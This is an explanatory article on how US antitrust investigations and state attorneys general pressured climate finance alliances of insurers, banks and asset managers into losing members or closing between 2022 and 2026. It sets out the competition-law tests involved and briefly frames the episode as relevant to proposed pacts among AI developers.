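# The collapse of climate finance alliances under US antitrust pressure, and what it means for AI safety pacts

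## What were the climate finance alliances, and what does competition law forbid?

A climate finance alliance is a voluntary group of banks, insurers or investors that make common commitments on greenhouse gas emissions. The largest aimed for net zero by 2050, meaning that removals of carbon from the atmosphere would balance any remaining emissions. Between 2023 and 2025 the alliances of insurers and banks collapsed, while Republican politicians in the United States accused their members of breaching antitrust law, the American name for competition law. Interest in the episode has revived since AI developers proposed in 2026 to coordinate the pace of their work, because that would also be an agreement between competitors.

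### Who set them up and who joined

Mark Carney, a UN special envoy and former governor of the Bank of England, launched the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ) on 21 April 2021. His partners included the UN's Race to Zero campaign and the presidency of COP26, the climate conference held in Glasgow that November, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2021). GFANZ was an umbrella group for alliances in separate industries, such as banking and insurance. Firms joined the alliance for their own industry, and Race to Zero had to accredit each alliance. At its launch, GFANZ had over 160 firms with $70 trillion in assets (United Nations, 2021). Its *About us* page later listed over 450 firms in 45 countries, with more than $130 trillion. These totals count some money twice, because a pension fund and the manager who invests for it can both be members.

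The Net-Zero Banking Alliance started on the same day as Carney's launch. It was convened by UNEP's Finance Initiative (UNEP FI), a partnership between the UN body and financial firms, according to UNEP FI's *43 banks launch net zero banking alliance*. Three months later the alliance had 53 banks from 27 countries, with almost a quarter of the world's banking assets. Membership passed 140 banks and $74 trillion in assets in 2024, according to ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C*. UNEP FI ran the secretariat, but bankers held 12 of the 13 seats on the steering group, and four of those seats initially went to North America.

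The insurers followed in July 2021. UNEP's *Public statement by the United Nations Environment Programme* dates the launch of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance to a G20 climate summit that month, and UNEP FI (2021) announced it from Venice on 11 July. Other accounts give 2019 or November 2021, but 2019 is the date for a different body, the Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance, which all eight founding insurers had already joined. The eight were all European: AXA, Allianz, Aviva, Generali, Munich Re, SCOR, Swiss Re and Zurich. UNEP FI's *NZIA becomes net-zero insurance gold standard* (2021) lists five recruits, from Kenya, South Korea, Cyprus, Germany and the Netherlands. The alliance was never mainly American, although several of its members did a great deal of business in the United States.

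Asset managers, the firms that invest money for pension funds and other clients, had their own group from 2020, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. Six investor and disclosure networks founded it, and in October 2024 it had 330 signatories managing $57.5 trillion, according to Ballotpedia's *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative*. The signatories at its launch managed just over $9 trillion, according to 3BL Media's *Leading Asset Managers Commit to Net Zero Emissions Goal*.

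Climate Action 100+ is older than GFANZ and separate from it. Five investor networks started it in December 2017 with 225 investors, and by June 2023 it had over 700, responsible for $68 trillion. It still had over 600 in July 2025, after the first departures, according to the updated version of Hastreiter (2024). The initiative targets other companies, using a "focus list" of some of the world's largest corporate emitters. Hastreiter (2024) counts 169 companies on the list.

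### Promises about a member's own business

Climate accounting divides a firm's emissions into those from its own operations (Scope 1), the energy it buys (Scope 2) and its suppliers and customers (Scope 3). A bank burns little fuel itself, but its Scope 3 emissions include those of its borrowers. Signatories of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Commitment Statement* (2021) promised to bring all three scopes, across their lending and investment, into line with net zero by 2050 and a maximum of 1.5°C of warming. They also promised to set targets for 2030 or sooner in the most polluting sectors, publish their progress every year and review the targets at least every five years.

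A bank can meet such a target by helping its borrowers pollute less, or by lending less to those that pollute most. Members said they would help borrowers pollute less, through "client engagement" and products for companies in transition. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* deny that members "directly or indirectly regulate capital flows to any country, sector or industry". But a bank could still meet a portfolio target by dropping coal companies, and that possibility interests antitrust lawyers.

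Under the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Governance arrangements* (2023), members formed no legally binding partnership, but each bank had to set its first targets within 18 months of joining and targets for all or most of the high-emitting sectors within 36 months. The secretariat checked each bank's public reports, first at 18 months and then annually. A bank that fell short agreed a plan to catch up. If that failed, the steering group could declare the bank inactive for up to six months or remove it from the membership list, the heaviest penalty available. The target-setting guidelines worked on a comply-or-explain basis, so a bank could depart from them if it gave its reasons, and it could leave the alliance with a week's notice. A plaintiff would argue that the checks and the threat of removal held competitors to a common course. A bank would answer that it chose its own climate scenario,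 targets and customers.

Insurers applied the idea to underwriting, the business of taking on other people's risks for a premium. They committed to net-zero underwriting portfolios by 2050, with interim targets every five years. The texts were written with competition law in mind. Insurance brokers, who place their clients' risks with insurers, signed the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance's *Statement of commitment by brokers* (2022). It leaves the route to net zero "to my company's discretion" and has members set their underwriting criteria "independently" and keep competitively sensitive information to themselves. Its final paragraph makes the whole commitment subject to competition law and allows for consultation with the authorities. Bacani (2021), who led the UNEP programme that convened the alliance, listed antitrust among its six initial work streams in *The UN-convened Net-Zero Insurance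 Alliance (NZIA)*.

By January 2023, the insurers' alliance was to publish a single target-setting protocol for all members, each of which then had six months to announce its own first target. In the launch announcement, Carney predicted that the alliance would "ultimately make underwriting contingent on" companies having credible net-zero strategies. No member signed any such condition, and a prediction by the chairman of GFANZ is weak evidence of what insurers agreed. But if they had agreed to it, they would have had a joint rule about whom to insure.

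The asset managers' promise was narrower because the money was not theirs. Under *The Net Zero Asset Managers Commitment*, the original ten-point text of the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, each manager named the share of its assets that it would run in line with net zero and set a 2030 target for that share. It reviewed the target at least every five years, with a view to covering 100 per cent of its assets. Clients' instructions and local law limited what it could do. The initiative warned any manager that disclosed no target within a year, and removed it after another year without one. The initiative relaunched in February 2026 with over 250 managers and a seven-point text (Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, 2026).

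### Joint pressure on other companies

Each manager also promised to write its own stewardship policy, a plan for using its votes and its meetings with management to influence the companies it invests in. Climate Action 100+ organised the same activity collectively. Under its *Signatory Handbook* (2023), signatories undertook to ask every focus company to make its board accountable for climate risk, cut emissions across its value chain in line with the Paris Agreement, and publish and carry out a transition plan. An investor that joined as a participant had to work on at least one company a year or risk removal from the list.

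Investors worked in teams. A lead investor drew up an annual plan for a company, with objectives and options for escalation if the company did not meet them, and the handbook encouraged at least two meetings a year. Contributing investors supplied analysis, helped with letters and attended the meetings. Climate Action 100+ also "flagged" certain shareholder resolutions, and lead investors were expected to report afterwards how they had voted on them, where their own policies and the law allowed.

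All this came with many disclaimers. Signatories had to decide alone on buying, selling and voting, and must not coordinate in ways that could restrict competition, such as "a joint refusal to deal", the handbook's own example. They could tell a company that they were part of an initiative of over 700 investors with $68 trillion, but not that those investors *backed* the engagement. A lawyer would see the difference, but a board of directors hears the same number either way. Climate Action 100+'s *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) maintains that the coalition complies with antitrust law, since investors may pursue together a goal that each has independently judged to be in its interest. That is the right legal test, but a group's own assurance that its members pass it is weak evidence that they do.

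The law treats the two kinds of promise differently because they involve different competitors and markets. Banks that pledge to clean up their own portfolios compete with one another to lend, so the possible harm is that their customers find credit harder to get or more expensive. Investors who press coal companies to produce less own shares in firms that compete to sell coal. The possible harm is to coal buyers, and it could arise even if no two coal companies ever spoke to each other.

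### What Section 1 bans

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff must prove there was an agreement, which means showing that at least two separate parties knowingly committed to a common scheme, according to *A Note on Corporate Climate Alliances and Legal Risk* (Dewey and Husselbee, 2023), a teaching note on the insurers' alliance. An insurer that decides by itself to stop covering coal mines does not break Section 1, even if its rivals notice and do the same. This is why the word "independently" appears so often in the alliances' documents.

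Once there is an agreement, a US court must decide how closely to examine it. Agreements to fix prices, rig bids, or divide up customers or territories are per se illegal, which means the court condemns them without considering their effects or the reasons for them. If five banks agreed to charge coal companies at least two percentage points more than other borrowers, that would be price fixing, and the banks could not defend it by arguing that it helped the climate.

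Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Suppose the same five banks adopt a common method for calculating the emissions tied to a loan, and each stays free to lend to whom it likes. A court would take the matter in three steps, which Dewey and Husselbee draw from the Supreme Court's *American Express* decision of 2018:

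1. The plaintiff must prove a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in a defined market.
2. If it does, the banks may show a procompetitive justification, for example that a shared method lets investors compare one bank with another.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the banks could have had the same benefit with less damage to competition.

Plaintiffs often fail at the first step of the rule of reason, and a common measuring method would be hard to attack. Dewey and Husselbee expect that a court would judge membership of a climate alliance under this rule. They also suggest that members could set the public benefit of lower emissions against higher short-term costs. That defence is doubtful, because only benefits to competition count under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would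 lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against competition.

An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to produce, develop or sell less than they otherwise would. Reducing supply raises prices, so courts usually treat a bare agreement of this kind like price fixing. Three coal producers that agreed to cut production by a tenth each year would face serious legal risk, even if they were sincerely concerned about the climate. A bank's output is credit, so a shared ceiling on lending to coal companies would raise the same objection.

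In a group boycott, competitors agree not to deal with a customer, a supplier or a rival. Ten insurers that agreed to refuse cover to any new coal mine would be boycotting a customer. The law on such boycotts is not fully settled. The Supreme Court treats them as automatically illegal mainly when firms with market power cut off suppliers or customers to stop them dealing with a competitor, and in *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) it limited the automatic rule to agreements between direct competitors. Because a coal mine does not compete with its insurers, a court might judge their agreement under the rule of reason, unless the plaintiff persuaded it that the refusal was really an agreement to sell less insurance.

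### Who can sue in the United States

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring an antitrust case, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The Justice Department can sue in the civil courts, and only it can prosecute antitrust crimes, for which individuals can go to prison and companies have paid fines of up to $925 million. The Federal Trade Commission brings cases under its own statute, which bans unfair methods of competition but does not cover banks.

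The fifty state attorneys general are their states' chief legal officers, and most are elected. They can enforce federal antitrust law in federal court. They can also enforce their own states' antitrust statutes, which Dewey and Husselbee describe as often stricter than the federal ones.

Finally, anyone whose business or property is harmed by a violation can sue and, if successful, recover three times the loss (treble damages) plus lawyers' fees. A mining company that proved it had lost $100 million because it could not get insurance would collect $300 million in damages. Each participant in the unlawful agreement is liable for the whole sum, and the Supreme Court held in 1981 that a defendant who pays has no right under federal antitrust law to make the others contribute. A small member of a large alliance therefore risks paying far more than its share.

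These plaintiffs act independently of one another. The Justice Department may say in a letter that it has no present intention of challenging an agreement, but the letter does not bind a state, a coal company or the next administration. In 1988, for example, California sued to undo a merger of two supermarket groups one day after the Federal Trade Commission had given its final consent. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the state could ask for the merged company to be broken up. That was a merger case, but the same division of powers applies to agreements under Section 1.

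### The European and British rules

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations and looser "concerted practices" if they may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of preventing, restricting or distorting competition. An agreement to fix prices or limit production normally restricts competition by object, so competition authorities do not have to prove that it had any effect. American law is similar up to this point.

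The difference lies in Article 101(3), which permits a restrictive agreement if the parties can show that it meets four conditions:

- it improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit;
- every restriction in it is indispensable to achieving that benefit;
- it leaves real competition in a substantial part of the market.

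Any type of agreement can in principle qualify for this exemption, though a price cartel has no realistic chance of it. In the 1990s, manufacturers with over 90 per cent of European washing machine sales agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The agreement restricted output, but the European Commission exempted it in 1999 because buyers would save on electricity and society would gain from lower emissions.

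British law has the same structure. The Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998 corresponds to Article 101(1) for trade within the United Kingdom, and section 9 of the Act repeats the four conditions in nearly the same words. Fines in both systems can reach a tenth of a firm's worldwide turnover, but an injured company that sues in Europe recovers its loss, not triple that amount. Both the Commission and the British authority have since published guidance on climate agreements that is more favorable to them than any US guidance.

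US antitrust law applies to agreements made abroad if they involve imports into the United States or have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American commerce. EU and UK competition laws also apply to foreign agreements if the parties carry them out in the EU or UK, or if the agreements have immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects there.

An alliance with members in 27 countries must therefore comply with several competition regimes at once, and in the United States any of the fifty states or any aggrieved customer can sue. Can legal threats there end a voluntary agreement that authorities elsewhere would permit? Would a pact between AI developers be any less vulnerable?

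## How did the alliances lose their members?

Republican politicians began invoking antitrust law against the climate finance alliances in 2022. Senators announced plans to fight "ESG collusion" (ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance factors that some investors weigh alongside profit). At the end of the year, House Republicans opened an investigation into whether the alliances were breaking antitrust law, according to Marsh (2023), in *Anti-ESG Rhetoric in U.S. Prompts Urgent Talks as Insurers Quit Climate Coalition*.

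Vanguard, the world's second-largest asset manager, left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in late 2022, saying that its membership had led to "confusion about the views of individual investment firms", Banking Dive reports. Other members did not rush to follow, and the initiative peaked in 2024 with more than 325 members, by Net Zero Investor's count. The insurers' alliance, which had no American members, was the first to collapse.

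### The insurers

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance had 30 members in late March 2023. At its peak, its members accounted for roughly 15 per cent of the world's insurance premiums. On 31 March one of its founders, Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, announced that it was leaving. Its chief executive, Joachim Wenning, said there was so little room to act collectively without "material antitrust risks" that the company would do better to pursue its climate goals alone, according to Insurance Journal's *Munich Re Exits Insurance Climate Group, Citing ‘Material’ Legal Risks* (2023).

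Zurich left within days and Hannover Re before the end of April. Both said they still had climate goals but preferred to pursue them outside the alliance. According to JD Supra, all three exits happened within a month.

The best-known threat against the insurers came after the first three departures. On 15 May 2023 the attorneys general of 23 states wrote to the alliance's members, care of its UN secretariat in Geneva. Sean Reyes of Utah and Jeff Landry of Louisiana led the group, according to the Utah Attorney General (2023). The letter came too late to have caused those departures, though the wider Republican campaign might have. The attorneys general quoted Munich Re's statement to the remaining members as a sign that other insurers had begun to see the problem.

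The attorneys general mainly objected to the protocol that the alliance had published in January. As they read it, each insurer had to adopt one climate target by that summer and three by the next. An insurer could, for example, promise to cut the emissions associated with its policies by 34 to 60 per cent by 2030, work towards having all its clients set science-based targets by 2040, or raise the share of its business that covered "climate solutions". In their letter, which the Kentucky Attorney General (2023) published, they alleged that such targets might amount to an illegal boycott or restraint of trade. The protocol said that members acted independently, but the attorneys general dismissed such disclaimers as "meaningless".

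The attorneys general also blamed the push to cut emissions for high petrol prices and "record-breaking inflation". This was the weakest part of the letter, because US inflation had peaked in mid-2022, half a year before the protocol came out. InvestmentNews' *GOP attorneys general go after climate-minded insurers* also reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had traced the inflation to volatile energy prices, supply-chain backlogs and price changes in the car industry.

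The attorneys general also made an accusation under state insurance law, separate from the antitrust one. Utah and Louisiana law lets an insurer treat customers differently only for reasons connected with the risk or the cost of covering them. An insurer that turned down an oil company because of its emissions could therefore break the law even if it had made the decision alone. The attorneys general applied this argument to any member that insured activities in the United States or controlled a company that did. They added that a European reinsurer could push American insurers into breaking the law by refusing to reinsure certain risks.

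The attorneys general singled out Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where many insurers sell cover for large and unusual risks. Lloyd's required the insurers in its market to submit a strategy with a credible path to net-zero underwriting by 2050. In their view, Lloyd's was forcing the policy on firms that had never joined the alliance.

The letter ended in a request for information, with no lawsuit attached. It asked each insurer for:

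- a detailed description of its communications with other members about their commitments, including how they would meet them;
- the same for the Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance, if the insurer belonged to that too;
- an explanation of its relationship with any American affiliate, with documents to show it;
- its communications with American companies, including customers and suppliers, about the commitments and any changes it had asked them to make;
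- the limits that its commitments had placed on it.

An insurer that answered in full would have given 23 possible plaintiffs a good deal of evidence about whether an agreement existed, and told them which American assets and businesses it had.

Swiss Re left about a week later. In a further release, the Utah Attorney General (2023) welcomed its departure on 23 May and noted that the company had reportedly given no reason. The alliance called emergency talks for 25 May. AXA, which chaired the alliance, and Allianz left that same day, as Intelligent Insurer's *Allianz, AXA, QBE, Sompo resign* (2023) reported. QBE of Australia announced its exit the next morning. SCOR, Sompo and the Spanish insurer Mapfre left in the same week.

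Lloyd's also left, less than a fortnight after the attorneys general had singled it out. *List of Insurers Exiting Climate Group Grows, Including Lloyd’s, Tokio Marine* (Clark, Sano and Marsh, 2023) reports that Tokio Marine, MS&AD and Catalana Occidente had left by 30 May as well. Wilkes (2023) found that the alliance's website then listed 17 members, down from 28 two weeks earlier.

Few of the insurers that left explained why. AXA said it would continue its sustainability work individually, and Sompo said its commitment to net zero "remains solid and unchanged". MS&AD promised to continue its "journey" to net zero with its stakeholders. Lloyd's said it would keep supporting the UN's Principles for Sustainable Insurance, a broader and looser set of commitments, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd’s, Tokio Marine exit net zero group after Europe’s Big Four* (2023). None of these statements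 gave a reason for leaving, and mallowstreet's *More insurers turn away from NZIA* noted that neither Lloyd's nor six others had provided one. Munich Re was unusual in openly citing antitrust law.

UNEP, which had convened the alliance, explained the exits more directly than most of the firms did. It attributed them to "the recent discussions within the United States" and said that they had come particularly from insurers with significant American business, according to ESG Today's *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds*. UNEP had an obvious interest in blaming outsiders, but its explanation fits the firms' behaviour better than a general loss of interest in climate policy would. SCOR, for example, announced its departure at the same shareholders' meeting where it presented new limits on insuring oil, gas and coal projects.

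ESG Today named nine insurers that had left, including Munich Re, AXA and Lloyd's, and reported that all nine had stayed in the Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance, although the attorneys general had accused that group as well. It suggested that these companies were easier to threaten over their insurance business, because the states regulate most of the insurance industry. If so, the danger came partly from insurance law.

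The alliance lasted another eleven months. The departure of Beazley, a London insurer, reduced the membership to 14, according to Commercial Risk's *Net Zero Insurance Alliance drops to 14 members*. Only two of the eight founders, Aviva and Generali, remained. UNEP issued a statement on the alliance on 5 July 2023, and UNEP FI's archive page describes the target-setting protocol as a "voluntary best practice guide". In January the protocol had included a six-month deadline for a first target. The softer status did not bring the large insurers back. At the last tally, the alliance had 11 members, according to Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose*.

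On 25 April 2024, UNEP closed the alliance and announced its successor, the Forum for Insurance Transition to Net Zero. The forum began with 19 insurers and reinsurers (UNEP FI, 2024). They included nine of the 14 members that had stayed in the alliance after Beazley left, as well as Beazley itself. None of the six founders that had left the alliance in 2023 joined the forum at the start.

The new forum appears to have been designed with legal risk in mind. UNEP chairs it and expects to publish its work. Insurance regulators advise the forum, as does a separate group of academics and campaigners. Its lawyers came from three international firms and specialised in antitrust, among other fields. The forum's first tasks included frameworks for "voluntary targets" and for insurers' transition plans, so its subject matter had barely changed from the alliance's. Butch Bacani, the UNEP official who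 had led work on the alliance and now chaired the forum, called the forum an "even safer space" for climate action in an interview reported by Dyson (2024).

The regulators' group had 16 founding members, including the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority and the EU's insurance supervisor. The insurance departments of California, Illinois and Washington State also joined. Some US states were helping the new forum a year after 23 states had threatened the old alliance, but an insurance department that supports the forum cannot stop an attorney general in another state.

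### Climate Action 100+

The pressure on Climate Action 100+ lasted longer and did less damage. In March 2023, the month Munich Re left the insurers' alliance, a group of Republican attorneys general whose leaders included Austin Knudsen of Montana questioned most of the largest US asset managers about their membership of climate groups. The attorneys general described "potential unlawful coordination" within Climate Action 100+, according to *JPMorgan, State Street Quit Climate Group, BlackRock Steps Back* (Jessop and Kerber, 2024).

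Three months later, in June 2023, Climate Action 100+ asked more of its members. Its earlier work had concentrated on disclosure, but "phase two" called on investors to press companies to cut emissions and carry out transition plans. It also asked them to engage with policymakers, and asked some to publish details of their talks with companies. Wilkes's *Big investor group urges action, not words, to meet climate goals* reported that BlackRock and State Street were both members at the time. Sixty more firms joined after the announcement.

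Meanwhile, the House Judiciary Committee, whose jurisdiction includes antitrust law, demanded documents from asset managers. It wrote to Vanguard in July 2023. In December it issued subpoenas to Vanguard and another manager, Arjuna Capital, alleging that neither had fully answered its earlier requests. It subpoenaed Vanguard even though the firm had never belonged to Climate Action 100+ and had left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative a year earlier.

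A congressional committee cannot bring an antitrust case, but it can obtain and publish internal documents, which a state or private plaintiff may then use in court.

The largest departures came on 15 February 2024. The asset management arms of JPMorgan and State Street quit, and BlackRock transferred its membership to a smaller subsidiary, BlackRock International. Together these decisions took nearly $14 trillion out of the initiative:

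- State Street managed $4.1 trillion. It said that phase two was inconsistent with its "independent approach" to voting its shares and dealing with companies.
- JPMorgan's unit managed $3.1 trillion. It said that it had built up its own capacity to engage with companies, including a team of 40 sustainable investing specialists, and no longer needed the group.
- BlackRock removed $6.6 trillion, about two-thirds of its assets. It believed that phase two conflicted with US laws requiring managers to act solely in their clients' long-term economic interest, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *JPMorgan e State Street deixam grupo climático; BlackRock reduz participação* (2024).

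None of the three firms blamed politics. Only BlackRock gave a legal reason, its duties to clients, which fall under a different body of law from antitrust. State Street cited its independence, which is closer to an antitrust concern because a firm that decides alone has made no agreement with others. But an asset manager may also want independence to keep control of its own votes.

BlackRock planned a new option for clients, particularly in Europe, who wanted decarbonisation among their investment goals, and said it would put financial results first for everyone else.

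Climate Action 100+ confirmed these changes and reported that PIMCO, another large American manager, had also left. It denied that phase two changed its purpose. Investors had asked companies to "take action to reduce" emissions from the beginning, it argued, and it was natural to follow a request for information about risks with a request to deal with them. That fairly describes the initiative's published aims, but it doesn't answer State Street's complaint, which was about what the new phase required of *investors*.

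Knudsen called the news "great" and urged every other asset manager to follow. But American managers could now lose business by leaving as well as by staying. Brad Lander, the New York City comptroller, who oversaw the city's public pension assets, said his office would consider the departures when deciding where to invest.

More members left over the rest of 2024. The Judiciary Committee renewed its investigation and wrote to over 130 members of the initiative. Goldman Sachs left, followed by subsidiaries of Franklin Templeton and the Canadian group Sun Life. On 13 December the committee's Republican majority published an interim report that counted more than 70 departures since the investigation began. The report listed "obligations under antitrust and competition laws" among the reasons, according to ESG Dive (2024). The majority also accused a "climate cartel" of organising the 2021 campaign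 that put three new directors on ExxonMobil's board. Members of the initiative have consistently denied breaking antitrust law.

The committee wanted to show that its investigation was working, but its count of more than 70 departures doesn't show how many firms left because of the investigation. Only 13 firms had left Climate Action 100+ before 15 February 2024, according to the initiative's spokesperson. If the two counts cover the same kinds of exit, more than 50 firms must have left in the following ten months. Some of these exits may have been routine. The initiative's member list, *Investor Signatories*, records the removal of 22 names on 23 August 2024 in an "administrative update", but doesn't give a reason for each removal.

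By December 2024 the list gave the membership as over 600 investors in 33 markets. Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2025*, published in January 2026, still gave it as "more than 600". A fall from over 700 to over 600 is consistent with the committee's count, but figures this rounded would hide a loss of several dozen members since 2024. They do show that the initiative survived and kept most of its members.

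Climate Action 100+ also kept its programme, which is due to run until 2030. Its investors still engage with 54 companies in North America, as many as in Europe. In its 2026 update, the initiative took some credit for Unilever's decision to examine the climate positions of 27 trade associations it belonged to, and for the Italian utility Enel's detailed plan to close its coal plants. The update is the initiative's own account and is weak evidence of what the companies would have done anyway, but it does show that members still work on companies together. However, the initiative has lost the full support of the biggest American asset managers, whose votes counted most at many of these companies.

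### The banks

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance kept its members longer than the insurers' alliance did. It was still growing in 2024, and two years of Republican investigations had not led members to leave in comparable numbers. That changed after Donald Trump won the presidential election in November. Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase all left between December 2024 and early January 2025, before his inauguration. Canada's six largest banks had also left by the end of January, according to ESG Dive (2025).

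The alliance required only a week's notice, and a bank could keep its own climate targets when it left. But the 12 banks that left in those weeks had been among the largest lenders in the alliance. Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026) later described the alliance as "virtually being wiped off the North American map".

In April 2025 the remaining members weakened the rules. Version 3 of the target-setting guidelines dropped the founding commitment's strict requirement that banks aim to limit warming to 1.5°C. If the change was meant to keep the large European banks, it failed. HSBC left in July, Barclays left in early August, and the Swiss bank UBS announced its withdrawal the same month.

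When UBS left, the alliance was already close to abandoning its membership model. On 27 August the steering group asked members to vote on turning the alliance into a "framework initiative", which would have no members and only provide guidance that any bank could use. The alliance paused its other work during the vote. The steering group said it was responding to members' views and that the new model was the most appropriate way to support banks (UNEP FI, 2025).

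Members approved the plan, and the alliance stopped operating on 3 October 2025. Jessop linked the closure to the departure of many members as American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust rules. Jeanne Martin of ShareAction, a British charity that campaigns for responsible investment, complained that the world's biggest banks had chosen to "step away from accountability".

The main practical change is that the secretariat's checks and the threat of removal are gone. The alliance's guidance remains public, and its fourth version refers to banks in general instead of the alliance and its signatories. A plaintiff would struggle to show that a bank had agreed to anything merely by using the guidance.

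The members also gave a mandate to explore how to continue the work. The alliance's spokesperson said that banks would help develop further plans over the next six to twelve months, or until October 2026 at the latest. The vote itself created the guidance as the alliance's successor.

### The asset managers

Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in 2022, but the initiative continued. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025, about six weeks after Texas and ten other states sued it, Vanguard and State Street over their coal investments. After BlackRock's exit, the initiative suspended its activities that same month and began reviewing whether it was still "fit for purpose".

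As part of the suspension, the initiative stopped tracking what signatories had done and removed the commitment statement, the list of signatories, their targets and the related case studies from its website, according to Ropes & Gray, an American law firm. For the next year, clients could no longer find every manager's promises in one place.

The review ended on 29 October 2025 with a weaker commitment. Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reported that members would no longer have to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050. The initiative said that the new text reflected "jurisdictional realities" and would suit managers from more markets. The text still refers to the Paris Agreement and to net zero as a *global* goal, but it sets no date by which members' own investments must meet that goal.

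The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative had about 330 signatories when it suspended its work, and had lost about 80 of them by its relaunch on 25 February 2026, according to *NZAM Revived* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026). The initiative put signatories' earlier targets back on its website unless they asked to review them, and gave those with unfinished targets another 12 months to publish them. More than 50 pension funds and other asset owners, with over $3.7 trillion between them, called on managers to take part.

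Amundi, UBS Asset Management and BNP Paribas Asset Management are among the managers that signed the new text, but BlackRock, Vanguard, JPMorgan, Invesco and Goldman Sachs are not, according to ESG Today's *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative Relaunches*. Vanguard could not easily return because a legal settlement now bars it from such groups, Grogan-Fenn reports.

Three American groups, State Street, T. Rowe Price and Wellington Management, kept their European businesses in the initiative without their American parents. BlackRock had done much the same with Climate Action 100+ two years earlier. Partial membership lets a firm show European clients that it belongs while limiting what it promises on behalf of clients in the United States, but it leaves most of a large American manager's assets outside the group.

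The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative was still recruiting in the autumn of 2026. Ofi Invest Asset Management, a French firm managing nearly €200 billion, joined on 29 September. Marchal (2026), in *Ofi Invest AM rejoint la Net Zero Asset Managers*, reports that 254 managers had signed the initiative's new text, compared with 325 signatories in January 2024.

The table compares the four groups. The first threats were aimed at climate alliances in general, except where the table cites a specific letter.

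| Group | Peak size | First threat | First large exit | Outcome | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | 30 insurers in March 2023, with about 15% of global premiums at its peak | Republican investigations, late 2022; letter from 23 attorneys general, 15 May 2023 | Munich Re, 31 March 2023 | Closed on 25 April 2024, after falling to 11 members | Forum for Insurance Transition to Net Zero, chaired by UNEP |
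| Climate Action 100+ | Over 700 investors with $68 trillion, 2023 | Republican investigations, late 2022; attorneys general's questions to asset managers, March 2023 | JPMorgan's and State Street's asset managers, 15 February 2024 | Still active in 2026, with more than 600 investors | None; due to run until 2030 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Over 140 banks with $74 trillion, 2024 | Republican investigations, late 2022 | Six large US banks, December 2024 to January 2025 | Closed on 3 October 2025 | Public guidance without members |
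| Net Zero Asset Managers initiative | About 330 managers with $57.5 trillion, 2024 | Republican investigations, late 2022 | Vanguard, late 2022 | Suspended in January 2025; relaunched on 25 February 2026, with 254 signatories to the new text | The same body, without the 2050 portfolio commitment |

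## Did the alliances break US antitrust law?

No court appears to have held that a firm broke antitrust law by joining a climate finance alliance. The closest test so far is *Texas v. BlackRock*, a lawsuit in which 13 states accuse three asset managers of conspiring to cut American coal production. By early November 2026 it had led to one settlement but no trial. Outside that lawsuit, the accusers have mostly made their case in letters, subpoenas and congressional reports, which do not have to meet a court's standard of proof.

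### The accusations

The 23 attorneys general who wrote to the insurers' alliance in May 2023 suspected a group boycott of fossil fuel companies. Normally, an insurer that turns away an oil company loses the premium to a rival, which protects the customer. But a rival that has promised to cut the emissions associated with its own policies has less reason to step in, so refusing puts the first insurer at less of a disadvantage. Large energy projects are especially vulnerable because they usually need several insurers and reinsurers to share the risk. On this theory, there could be a boycott even if the insurers never named the customers they would refuse.

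The investor networks behind the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative expected signatories to immediately stop "all financial or other support" to companies expanding coal production, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. This expectation was not one of the ten points that managers signed, but a plaintiff could present it as the organisers' own explanation of what the managers had promised.

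Another accusation is that investors got companies they partly owned to restrict output together. If the same few shareholders held a large part of every coal company and told all of them to produce less, each could cut output without worrying that the others would take its customers. The House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority made a related claim about oil when it accused a "climate cartel" of organising the campaign that changed ExxonMobil's board. That example is weaker because if ExxonMobil alone cut output, its rivals could pump more.

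The attorneys general also objected to the shared targets. The protocol gave insurers a choice of targets but, as the attorneys general read it, no member could choose to do nothing. Before joining, each insurer could decide for itself whether to act. An agreement among competitors to do a minimum is still an agreement, even if each may do more. The same argument applies to the banks, which also had deadlines for setting targets.

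### The defence

The alliances stressed that their commitments were voluntary. This is true but doesn't help them much, since firms join price-fixing cartels voluntarily too.

The alliances had a better argument, which was that members still set their own targets and prices and chose their own customers. One bank could meet its target by financing a steel company's cleaner furnace, while a rival met its own by dropping the same company. If both banks would have set similar targets anyway, to satisfy their shareholders or regulators, the alliance restrained competition very little. But it is hard to prove what a bank would have done alone. The secretariat's checks and the threat of removal also suggest that the organisers expected some members to need pressure.

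Investors, banks and insurers could also argue that they do not sell coal or oil, so they would not collect the higher price that firms in an ordinary cartel get by restricting output. This defence is stronger for investors than for banks and insurers, which could harm their own customers by agreeing to lend or insure less.

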